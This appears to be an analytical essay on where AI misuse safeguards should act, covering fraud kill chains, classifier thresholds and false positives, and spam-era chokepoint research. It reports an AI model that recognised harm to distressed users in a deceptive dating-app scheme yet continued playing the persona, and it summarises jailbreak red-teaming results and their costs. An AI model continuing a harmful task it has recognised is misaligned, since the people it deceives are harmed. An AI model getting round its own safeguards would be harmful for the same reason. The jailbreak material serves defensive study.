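# Directing AI misuse safeguards at the steps an attacker cannot easily avoid

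## How AI systems are misused and where a safeguard can act

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Criminals have used chatbots to write to fraud victims, hackers to break into companies, and security agencies to build surveillance software. Researchers also worry that someone could get help with a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that run AI systems try to prevent misuse with safeguards, the most familiar of which is the chatbot refusing a harmful request.

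But a request is only part of what an attacker has to do. A fraudster also needs accounts, people to defraud and somewhere for the money to go, and a poisoner needs ingredients. A safeguard can therefore judge what someone asks for or make the steps they must take harder. Which approach is better depends on the *harm pathway*, the sequence of steps an attacker must take between wanting to cause harm and causing it. Making steps harder works only if the pathway contains a *hard-to-avoid step*, or *chokepoint*, which has few substitutes, each slow or costly to obtain.

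Security specialists have for years mapped attacks as a series of steps, often called a "kill chain". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, described several, including one for computer intrusions and one for covert propaganda campaigns. Fraud also has a kill chain, which is a good starting point because fraud leaves more evidence than most kinds of misuse.

### One scam, from the first account to the money

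OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. Such operations follow the Fraud Attack Chain, a five-stage model that Meta introduced in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025).

The operators need premises, equipment and staff before they can write to victims. OpenAI reported that this network was based in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds, and found users keeping records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Police and governments can act at this stage, and Meta considers them uniquely placed to do so.

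Scammers next need accounts on an AI service, dating sites, social media and messaging apps. Each of these companies can reject a suspicious registration or remove the account later. Scammers can also use accounts created in advance. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone had mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and left dormant, probably for later use in scams. The accounts had posted little or nothing, so Meta had almost no content to judge. It found them partly through names that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use and through signs present at registration.

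Once the accounts were set up, the Cambodian operators used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. An AI provider can refuse this work or ban the users, and a messaging platform can remove the accounts that contact victims, but each company sees only its own part of the operation. OpenAI began its investigation after WhatsApp passed on a lead, and later shared signals with other companies and the authorities.

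A cryptocurrency investment scam succeeds only when the victim pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how these scams usually work. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits, and is offered loans to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of fraud in 2025.

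A bank could stop a payment at this point, but it has little evidence of fraud because the customer starts the transfer. The payment is also often the final step in the scam, a JPMorgan Chase manager told Payments Dive, a trade publication. Banks can sometimes still freeze the money after it is sent. Under the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, agents ask the receiving bank to freeze the account. In 2025 they did this for 3,574 incidents with losses of about $833 million, and banks froze $507 million, or 61%, a high rate for money that has already left the victim's account. But the process covers transfers to domestic accounts, and $833 million is only about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year.

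Finally, the scammers have to launder the proceeds. Meta says its investigations confirm that AI has not automated the whole fraud chain, and that scammers still face bottlenecks in the financial system, where they must set up convincing entities that can accept funds, move money without losing the victim's trust, and launder it. This supports safeguards that act on steps rather than wording. But Meta has an interest in sharing responsibility with banks, while banks, according to Payments Dive, want social media platforms to do more upstream.

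Police can act at the end of the pathway as well as at the beginning. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports an operation in which Meta disabled over 150,000 accounts and the Royal Thai Police made 21 arrests. A larger operation in May 2026 contributed to 63 arrests. But Meta also sees signs of displacement, in which attackers move to another route, provider or target after defenders block one. Scam centers under pressure in Southeast Asia have surfaced in other countries.

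### Three kinds of safeguard

A *request-level safeguard* is a refusal or filter that judges a single request and its answer. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and many add a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. A refusal comes before any harm, but the user can try again with very little effort. Meta observed users trying several workarounds in a single session after a refusal.

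*Account-level enforcement* means investigating, restricting or banning an account because of its behavior over time. OpenAI's action against the Cambodian network is an example. Investigators can connect requests and accounts that look unremarkable individually, but they tend to act late. OpenAI estimated that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets before it acted.

The remaining safeguards are *controls outside the AI company*, which are the measures taken by banks, messaging platforms, app stores, laboratory suppliers and police. They work whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. This matters because, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation.

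Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a dating-app scheme in which a China-based studio built more than 20 apps and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to play the people users met, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that "the monetization and deception were not visible from inside any exchange." A filter on single requests therefore had little evidence to act on, though there was some in a few sampled conversations, where Claude's reasoning identified the harm but Claude continued anyway.

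Anthropic banned the accounts and gave details to Apple and Google, whose app stores offer a safeguard outside the AI company. Users wanted live video calls as proof that their matches were real, so the studio also had to recruit and pay real people to make them, a need that no model could remove.

Requests are hard to judge largely because of *dual use*, meaning that the same capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a professional testing the network's defenses. In biology, Anthropic notes, information that could contribute to a weapon could also contribute to a vaccine. Legitimate and malicious users often word their questions identically.

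### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain is a general framework for deciding where to intervene. It has three stages: an actor acquires the capabilities for the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. Their shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, uses pornographic deepfakes as an example. A developer can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery (the capability stage), platforms can identify the images and stop people sharing them (mitigation), and courts can punish offenders (response).

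The first stage includes refusals, restrictions on who may use a model, controls on the computing hardware behind it, and controls on the non-AI resources that a misuse requires, such as chemicals or the authentic-looking accounts that a propaganda campaign needs. A measure at this stage can also support later ones without blocking anything. For example, if a provider can trace a text back to the user who generated it, police with a warrant can start their investigation with that user.

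Nearly every intervention hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They express it as a product:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses. Each total is the number of cases times the average harm or value per case. The Targetedness Ratio compares the intervention's effect on misuses with its effect on legitimate uses. It is the share of misuses caught times the average effect on those misuses, divided by the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake times the average effect on those uses.

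As an illustration, suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 4, so the filter prevents four times as much harm as the good it blocks. If the filter blocks 10% of legitimate uses instead, the product falls to 0.8 and the filter does more harm than good. If each misuse is also ten times as harmful, the product rises to 8 and this filter is worth having. Nobody can measure these quantities well for rare catastrophes, so the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for calculating an answer.

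Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer mitigation and response, because people who act later know more about what the attacker did. They think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: interventions at the other stages are not effective enough, the harm from misuse is large, and a targeted restriction is available. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition because defense against them is difficult and retaliation is dangerous, so states try to limit who can get them. Spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to one recipient, is harder to target with a restriction because a developer can rarely tell such a message from a marketing email. They favor measures that help later defenses in that case.

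Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) also consider early interventions blunt. Their primer for lawmakers, *Mapping AI Policy*, lists this bluntness among the factors that should shape policy, and advises legislators to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best positioned to prevent it. Meta, however, argues that acting earlier in the fraud chain raises attackers' costs and reduces harm.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anderljung and Hazell are discussing a general capability, such as writing persuasive text, which millions of people use legitimately. Meta is discussing the early steps of a scam, such as keeping half a million dormant accounts, which almost nobody has an honest reason to do. An intervention's bluntness depends on how many legitimate users rely on the step it targets, and an early step can have very few.

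### What different attackers need

Attackers differ in what they want from AI and in what they lack. *Uplift* is how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth. The same model can give one attacker a great deal of uplift and another almost none.

Profit-seekers range from lone fraudsters to organized crime groups. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the scammers the company banned that year mainly used AI to do familiar things faster, such as translating messages and writing social media posts. AI mostly helps profit-seekers operate at a larger scale. They need to get paid by enough victims to cover their costs, so a defender can defeat a scam by making it unprofitable, even if it remains possible.

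State groups usually want information or control, and they don't need victims to send them money. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organizations, including government ministries and companies in the drone industry. Freezing bank transfers would not have protected any of them, but a group like this cannot avoid having to get into its target's systems.

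A state may also control the step that would stop other attackers. According to Anthropic, a consultant likely working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A criminal would have great trouble getting that access. The consultant also designed the platform to bypass the legal requirement for a court order, which removed another outside control. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system ran on the agency's premises with a local model.

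A lone actor seeking mass harm needs no revenue and may need to succeed only once, so measures that reduce profits or limit volume have little effect. But someone working alone is likely to lack expertise, a laboratory and materials, so a model's refusal can hinder them more than it would a trained specialist. Anthropic says it designed its biological classifier to keep information on known, potentially catastrophic weapons from novices.

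Physical materials may be even harder for an attacker to avoid. Anderljung and Hazell discuss a 2021 experiment in which two researchers used a drug-discovery model to list over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. Someone would still have to make the molecules before they could poison anyone, and Anderljung and Hazell think that non-AI measures, such as screening by companies that synthesize chemicals to order, probably matter more than restrictions on the model.

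Public evidence about such people using AI is thin. The five biological cases in Anthropic's report all concern working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. The argument for controlling materials therefore rests mainly on what a lone attacker would lack rather than on observed attempts. The scientists in those cases had far more of what they would need. One grant application came from a state-associated laboratory with access to high-containment facilities and plans to work with live viruses. A supplier that checks its customers could seriously hinder an amateur but would probably delay a laboratory like that very little.

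## What can be judged from a single request

A request-level safeguard can work only if the request or its answer reveals the harm. When someone asks how to make a known weapon, the provider has nearly all the information it needs. It has almost none when someone asks for a friendly message to a stranger, because a scammer and a shy person could make the same request.

### What a classifier receives and decides

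In the simplest arrangement, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found gaps in this arrangement, because some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request first, then keeps checking the answer against the request while the model is still writing.

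Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the team first screened conversations with a classifier that needs less. It passes anything suspicious, around a tenth of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that decides whether to block. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal activity, which adds very little compute because the model has already computed it. This gives the system another view of the conversation but no new facts about the person having it.

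Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples based on a "constitution", a set of rules describing what to block and what to allow. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developers choose the threshold at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but produces more *false positives*, which are legitimate requests that get blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of content that the company blocks as a precaution even though it is very likely benign.

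A safeguard can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. The current version, Fable 5.2, is open to everyone because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

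A gentle response makes sense because even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of every million exchanges come from attackers, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. It will block about 500 legitimate exchanges along with the 9 harmful ones. Those errors may be acceptable when the aim is to stop a catastrophe, but they would make a block a poor basis for banning anyone.

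### What the text leaves out

A classifier usually has no reliable information about who is asking, why, or what they will do with the answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that this makes errors unavoidable. Because legitimate and malicious users can ask the same question, a provider that judges only content will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones, however strict it is. A model can try to infer the context from the request, but the user can invent that context. Wybitul proposes that providers verify users' credentials instead.

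Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a use is safe depends on the setting, which an adversary can hide from the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

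Disinformation poses a similar problem. A model that refused to write anything false could still help a propagandist by producing accurate news summaries, to which the propagandist could add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the familiar problem of users tricking models as potentially fixable. They are concerned with misuse that needs no trick, because the model is doing legitimate work as far as anyone could tell from the conversation. They therefore want most defenses placed where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses for phishing. They think refusals have some use, but they expect a model without context to refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful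 ones.

### Ordinary conversations in a fraud

The dating-app scheme that Anthropic uncovered fits this argument. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but that averages fewer than 100 for each user it talked to, which would raise little suspicion between two people getting to know each other.

The fraud was in the business around the messages. The studio advertised falsely and mixed about three AI personas with every real person in the same feed. Users had a limited quota of messages and paid for more with in-app coins. None of this was visible in a single conversation. An honest companion app, whose customers know that the character is artificial, could use much the same messages. Other models drafted replies for the studio's paid workers and edited profile images, so the companies behind those models had even less evidence of the fraud.

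Claude had some clues. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos and video calls. In some of the sampled conversations where Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, the user had mentioned a serious illness or was in acute distress. A stricter model would have broken character at that point, and arguably Claude should have too. Breaking character would have helped those users but not exposed the business, because instructions to stay in character are also common in games and fiction.

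Anthropic reports the same difficulty with a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each seemed ordinary. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls, so a filter on single requests had at least one good chance to catch the scheme.

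Attackers who state their purpose are the easiest to refuse. Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building tools to spy on people in Iran, but the safeguards were less consistent when individual tasks looked harmless. Anthropic treats overt malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. Refusals are therefore likely to stop careless attackers more often than careful ones, and a provider that measures its protection only by counting refusals will overestimate it.

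### Toxin research that the classifier allowed

The dating-app messages contained no dangerous knowledge. In two of the biological cases in Anthropic's report, the conversations included sensitive science, but the classifier still let most of the work through.

One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venom toxins and build software that optimized their properties. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered toxins that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned a range of toxins on a computer for a national research program, with mostly therapeutic goals.

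Anthropic says that the classifier allowed this by design, because it targets known weapons and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Blocking the whole field could hinder work on useful drugs. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The company concluded that in highly technical areas like this, where nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

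Much of Anthropic's concern came from the circumstances of the work. Both projects had state support, and the second researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Both researchers also used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned them for this, which did not require deciding whether the science was dangerous.

The classifier also allowed the grant application for work with live viruses described in the previous section, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, but the same findings could help someone who wanted to keep the virus dangerous. A closer reading of the application would not have shown which use its author intended.

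### Where classifiers have limited the harm

Classifiers made more difference to a researcher studying how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans. A variant that did could cause a pandemic. Knowing how such a variant might arise could give early warning of it, but could also help someone create it.

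Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only these models, from Anthropic's weakest class, were used because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more.

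That is the company's judgment of its own product, and it did not report a direct comparison. The research also continued, and the group probably already had virus samples. Still, the classifier left the researcher with a worse assistant for weeks, without any information about who the researcher was or what they intended. It only had to detect a subject that very few people need help with. The benefit depends on the weaker models staying weak and on the researcher not finding a better one elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's cases, the developer of a research platform sent blocked biology requests to other companies' models.

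The case also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. In 2024 they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the result. The physical steps are still hard. But Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else, and refusing then withholds much more than when the answer is easy to find online. Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate in predicting that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

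### How hard classifiers are to get past

A safeguard that detects the right subject is of little use if anyone can get around it. Testers therefore look for *universal jailbreaks*, which are reusable methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field.

Cunningham and colleagues asked people to attack successive versions of their system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Four jailbreaks drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight questions from the older system, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one got the final version to answer all eight questions in as much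 detail as an unprotected model. Experts working outside the test program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less capable model. The team measured two jailbreaks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. The team found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that other methods might reduce capability less.

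The cost of jailbreaking a model varies widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested.

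A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone amateur but would hardly deter a state. The figure also assumes an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls its results a floor and does not certify any model as secure.

In December 2025, the UK government said that its AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that safeguards were improving. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort. Companies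 can evidently make the safeguards on particular subjects much harder to get past when they invest in them.

When testers fail to find a jailbreak, that is good evidence that a safeguard withstands their methods, but much weaker evidence that it withstands other people's. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Within weeks, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. It returned with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

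Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and difficult to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, a classifier also works by making an attacker spend more time and effort, and it needs other safeguards that can act during the delay.

### What false positives cost

Better classifiers have greatly reduced some false positives. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose earlier version refused 0.38% of exchanges in real traffic. When they ran the new version in the background on live traffic, it flagged 0.05%.

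That system covers a narrow set of weapons. The classifiers on Fable 5 also cover cybersecurity, much of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said at launch that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But a classifier that covers more subjects will interrupt more legitimate work even if it is equally accurate.

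In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Patients could get help with lab results and students with their coursework, and healthcare professionals could use the model for more clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and on a help page Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

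The August update removed the mistakes that could be fixed by classifying the text of a request more accurately. The original classifier was too crude to separate a question about a cholesterol test from a very different question about making a weapon. But a virologist may ask exactly the same question as an attacker, so more training cannot separate the two unless the provider learns something about the user.

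Providers also tend to set wider safety margins for more capable models. After complaints about Fable 5's safeguards, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives as the company refined its classifiers for new threats. In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. But the company also allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders need to do as much as attackers.

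### Which harms a refusal suits

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their original example was nonconsensual sexual images, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone consented. They corrected the essay, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

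That correction is more useful than the essay's title. A model cannot tell the good request from the bad one in either case, but the cases differ in how much people lose when it refuses both requests. Anderljung and Hazell make the same comparison in their tradeoff formula.

Refusals and classifiers therefore suit content that legitimate users rarely need, especially if the harm would be severe. The clearest examples are abuse imagery and instructions for known weapons of mass destruction. Work to make a dangerous virus spread more easily is nearly as clear a case, because the few scientists with a good reason to do it can ask for access in other ways. Blocking openly malicious requests is also worthwhile, since it hardly affects honest users.

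Classifiers that judge single requests are poorly suited to stopping scams, phishing, propaganda and illicit purchasing. These schemes use the kinds of messages and paperwork that millions of people need every day, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would make the model useless for ordinary work. Banks, email providers, app stores and customs officials can act on payments, links, advertising and shipments that never pass through the model.

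Requests about toxicology, virology and offensive security are harder to classify. Broad blocks can keep strong capabilities from attackers, as the influenza case suggests, but they most hurt the professionals who could do the most good with those capabilities. The best argument for such blocks is that they give a provider time to check who its users are and open the model to those it trusts.

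## How to tell whether a step is hard to avoid

Email companies have filtered messages by content for far longer than AI companies have, but spam has survived. In *Interview with Stefan Savage* (;login:, 2011), the computer scientist described how his team infiltrated Storm, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Receiving servers dropped 75% of the messages immediately, and spam filters caught most of the rest. Very few recipients clicked a link, and even fewer placed an order. But Storm sent so many messages that it could still bring in significant revenue.

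Savage had been reading about the drug war, where attempts to cut supply failed partly because people misunderstood the economics of distribution. He thought computer security had a similar blind spot. His group set out to map the whole spam business and find its weak points, and published the results in *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011). Their method gives a practical test of whether a step is hard to avoid.

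### From the email to the parcel

Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses that spammers advertised between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies and others from spam-sending malware that the team ran in isolation. The team's software visited enough sites to cover 98% of the addresses and grouped similar pages. The team concentrated on shops selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and found that about 69,000 domain names led to only 45 businesses.

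These businesses, called affiliate programs, run the online shops, take payments and arrange delivery. The spammers are usually independent advertisers who earn a commission of 30–50% on each sale. The researchers attempted 120 purchases to find out where the money went. For 76 of them, they received transaction data that identified the shop's bank. Payment went through for 56 orders, and all but seven of those arrived.

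One order shows how long the chain can be. A botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link to a domain name bought nine days earlier from a Russian registrar. A server in China directed the browser to a website in Brazil called Pharmacy Express. The payment page came from an address in Turkey, and the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a parcel arrived from Chennai, India.

A step can be necessary without being a chokepoint. The shop needed a domain name, a web server, a bank and a supplier, and losing any of them would have stopped the sale. But the interruption would hardly matter if the shop could buy a replacement in minutes.

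### What it costs to lose a resource

Levchenko and colleagues compare the defender's overhead, meaning the effort an intervention takes, with its impact on the spammer's business. The impact has two parts:

Business impact = replacement cost + revenue lost during replacement

*Replacement cost* is the money and time an attacker spends, and the risk they take, to regain a resource that a defender took away. Lost revenue is what the attacker's business would have earned in the meantime.

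A rough calculation shows how much the impact of blocking a step can vary. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015), a survey of research on online crime, cites an illegal pharmacy business with sales of over $65 million a year, or about $178,000 a day. Suppose it has 3,000 domain names that each bring in the same amount. If a defender takes one down for a day, the business loses about $60 in sales and has to buy another name. If it cannot take card payments for five days, it loses about $890,000 in sales, plus the cost of setting up a new account. To do as much damage through domain names, a defender would have to take down all 3,000 and stop the business from replacing any for five days.

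Some customers would come back later, so these figures overstate the losses. Levchenko and colleagues also could not measure every cost precisely, but they argue that the steps differ enough for rough figures to show which one matters most.

### Comparing domains, hosting, payment and delivery

The study's figures for each step were as follows.

| Step | Concentration | Alternatives | Cost or time to replace |
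|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar held almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | From $30 a month for a server |
| Card payment | Three banks served over 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume | Few banks willing to take such customers | Usually days or weeks |
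| Delivery | 13 suppliers | Probably plentiful | Not measured |

A step can be concentrated in a single company and still be easy to avoid. If the registrar NauNet had suspended its spam domains, it would have disrupted a large share of the trade, but the spammers could have bought new names elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Stopping them would have required registrars around the world to cooperate, which Levchenko and colleagues describe as slow and politically difficult.

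*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) studied what happened when the organization that manages domain names ending in .cn tightened its rules. A name had cost spammers as little as one yuan, or about 15 US cents. In December 2009 the organization began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. Spammers immediately stopped registering .cn names and moved to Russia's .ru. They kept using their old names in emails for another six weeks, probably because they had a stockpile. The total volume of spam did not change.

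The price of a Chinese domain name had risen 69-fold, but the cost of replacing one had hardly changed, because a Russian name worked just as well. The price that matters is that of the cheapest adequate substitute, which a defender who controls only one supplier cannot raise much. Liu and colleagues also studied an agreement by eNom, a large US registrar, to take down illegal pharmacies' domains. They again found that activity moved elsewhere without falling appreciably overall.

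More recent research confirms that attackers care about price. ICANN (2025), the organization that coordinates the domain name system, funded a study of more than 29,000 domains, half of them malicious. Low prices, automated registration and missing identity checks made abuse more likely. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports that the study associated a price one dollar lower with 6.6% more malicious domains, and a one-dollar discount with 49% more. These figures help explain why attackers prefer certain registrars, but they do not show how many attackers would give up if every registrar charged more. Interisle, a consulting firm, found a registrar where 88% of registrations were malicious. Abuse has stayed concentrated at certain registrars, but cheap domains are still available and criminals still buy millions of domains a year.

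Web hosting was even harder to restrict. A defender might have to shut down every machine serving a site, while the spammer could rent another server or use more hijacked computers. In Asia, access to a thousand hijacked computers cost only $5–10.

Payment was much harder to replace. There are thousands of banks, but the researchers' purchases went through only 13, because few banks knowingly accept what the industry calls high-risk merchants. A shop that wants its own account must pass checks by the bank, a payment processor and a card network. Some middlemen offer accounts they have already set up, but the researchers found none who could provide one in less than five days. The middlemen also hold back part of the shop's money in case of problems.

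Defenders also had less work to do. One test purchase could identify a shop's bank, and only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reached enough Western customers to matter. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US banks refuse certain types of payment to banks that served spammers. They thought defenders could update such a blacklist faster than shops could open new accounts. The politics would be harder, partly because selling these goods was not clearly illegal in the countries where the shops banked.

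The researchers came across 13 suppliers and 13 banks, but did not consider delivery a chokepoint. Many sellers on business-to-business websites offered to ship directly to customers, so the shops could probably find other suppliers. That conclusion is less certain, because the team ordered only a few different products and did not measure how long a shop took to change suppliers.

For four months after the main study, the team kept placing orders to see whether the shops changed banks. Many did not, and most of those that did moved to a bank the team had already seen. Only one new bank appeared, which supports the claim that few banks were willing to serve the shops. However, three of the largest programs, which together accounted for nearly 60% of the spam for these goods, all moved to that new bank at about the same time, so large businesses could evidently find another bank when they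 wanted one. The study did not test what would happen if someone tried to cut the shops off, but Thomas and colleagues report that later action of this kind disrupted payments for months at a time.

### Services that criminals buy from each other

Criminals no longer have to build everything they use. Thomas and colleagues distinguish *profit centers*, which bring in money from victims, from *support centers*, which sell goods and services to other criminals. A spammer selling fake handbags on Twitter can buy accounts from a merchant. The merchant pays for internet addresses, phone numbers and people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated registrations.

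Such markets can greatly reduce replacement costs. After defenders took down the MegaD botnet, it was back to its original operation within a month, and Thomas and colleagues note that botnet owners can buy access to more infected computers. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but did nothing to prevent new registrations, and the merchants were selling accounts again within two weeks. The largest disruption they describe began in 2008, when internet companies disconnected McColo, a network that hosted the control systems for some of the biggest botnets. Spam fell by over 35%, but the spammers moved to other providers over the next five months.

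These markets also make criminals depend on the same supplies. If many kinds of fraud use the same cheap phone numbers, making those numbers scarce raises the cost of every kind. When Google required phone verification, the price of a thousand accounts rose from roughly $30 to $500, although merchants later found cheaper ways to get foreign SIM cards. Google then restricted certain mobile carriers and blocked free internet phone services that criminals often abused. This raised account prices by 30–40% but did not end the trade.

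Whether such an increase deters buyers depends on how much they can earn before the account stops working. Thomas and colleagues call this a resource's durability. A solved CAPTCHA works once, while a stolen account works until its owner recovers it. If an account costs 50 cents and earns $5 before the platform removes it, a 40% price increase makes little difference. If the platform removes it before it earns 50 cents, the buyer loses money. A company can therefore make a step unprofitable by acting faster, even if it cannot make the resource scarce.

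Advertised prices are an imperfect guide to these costs because some sellers are scammers or charge far more than their competitors. Thomas and colleagues say it remains unclear how widely criminals use these services. They consider the evidence that interventions have lasting effects preliminary, and call for research that tracks prices, revenue and recovery times after each one.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

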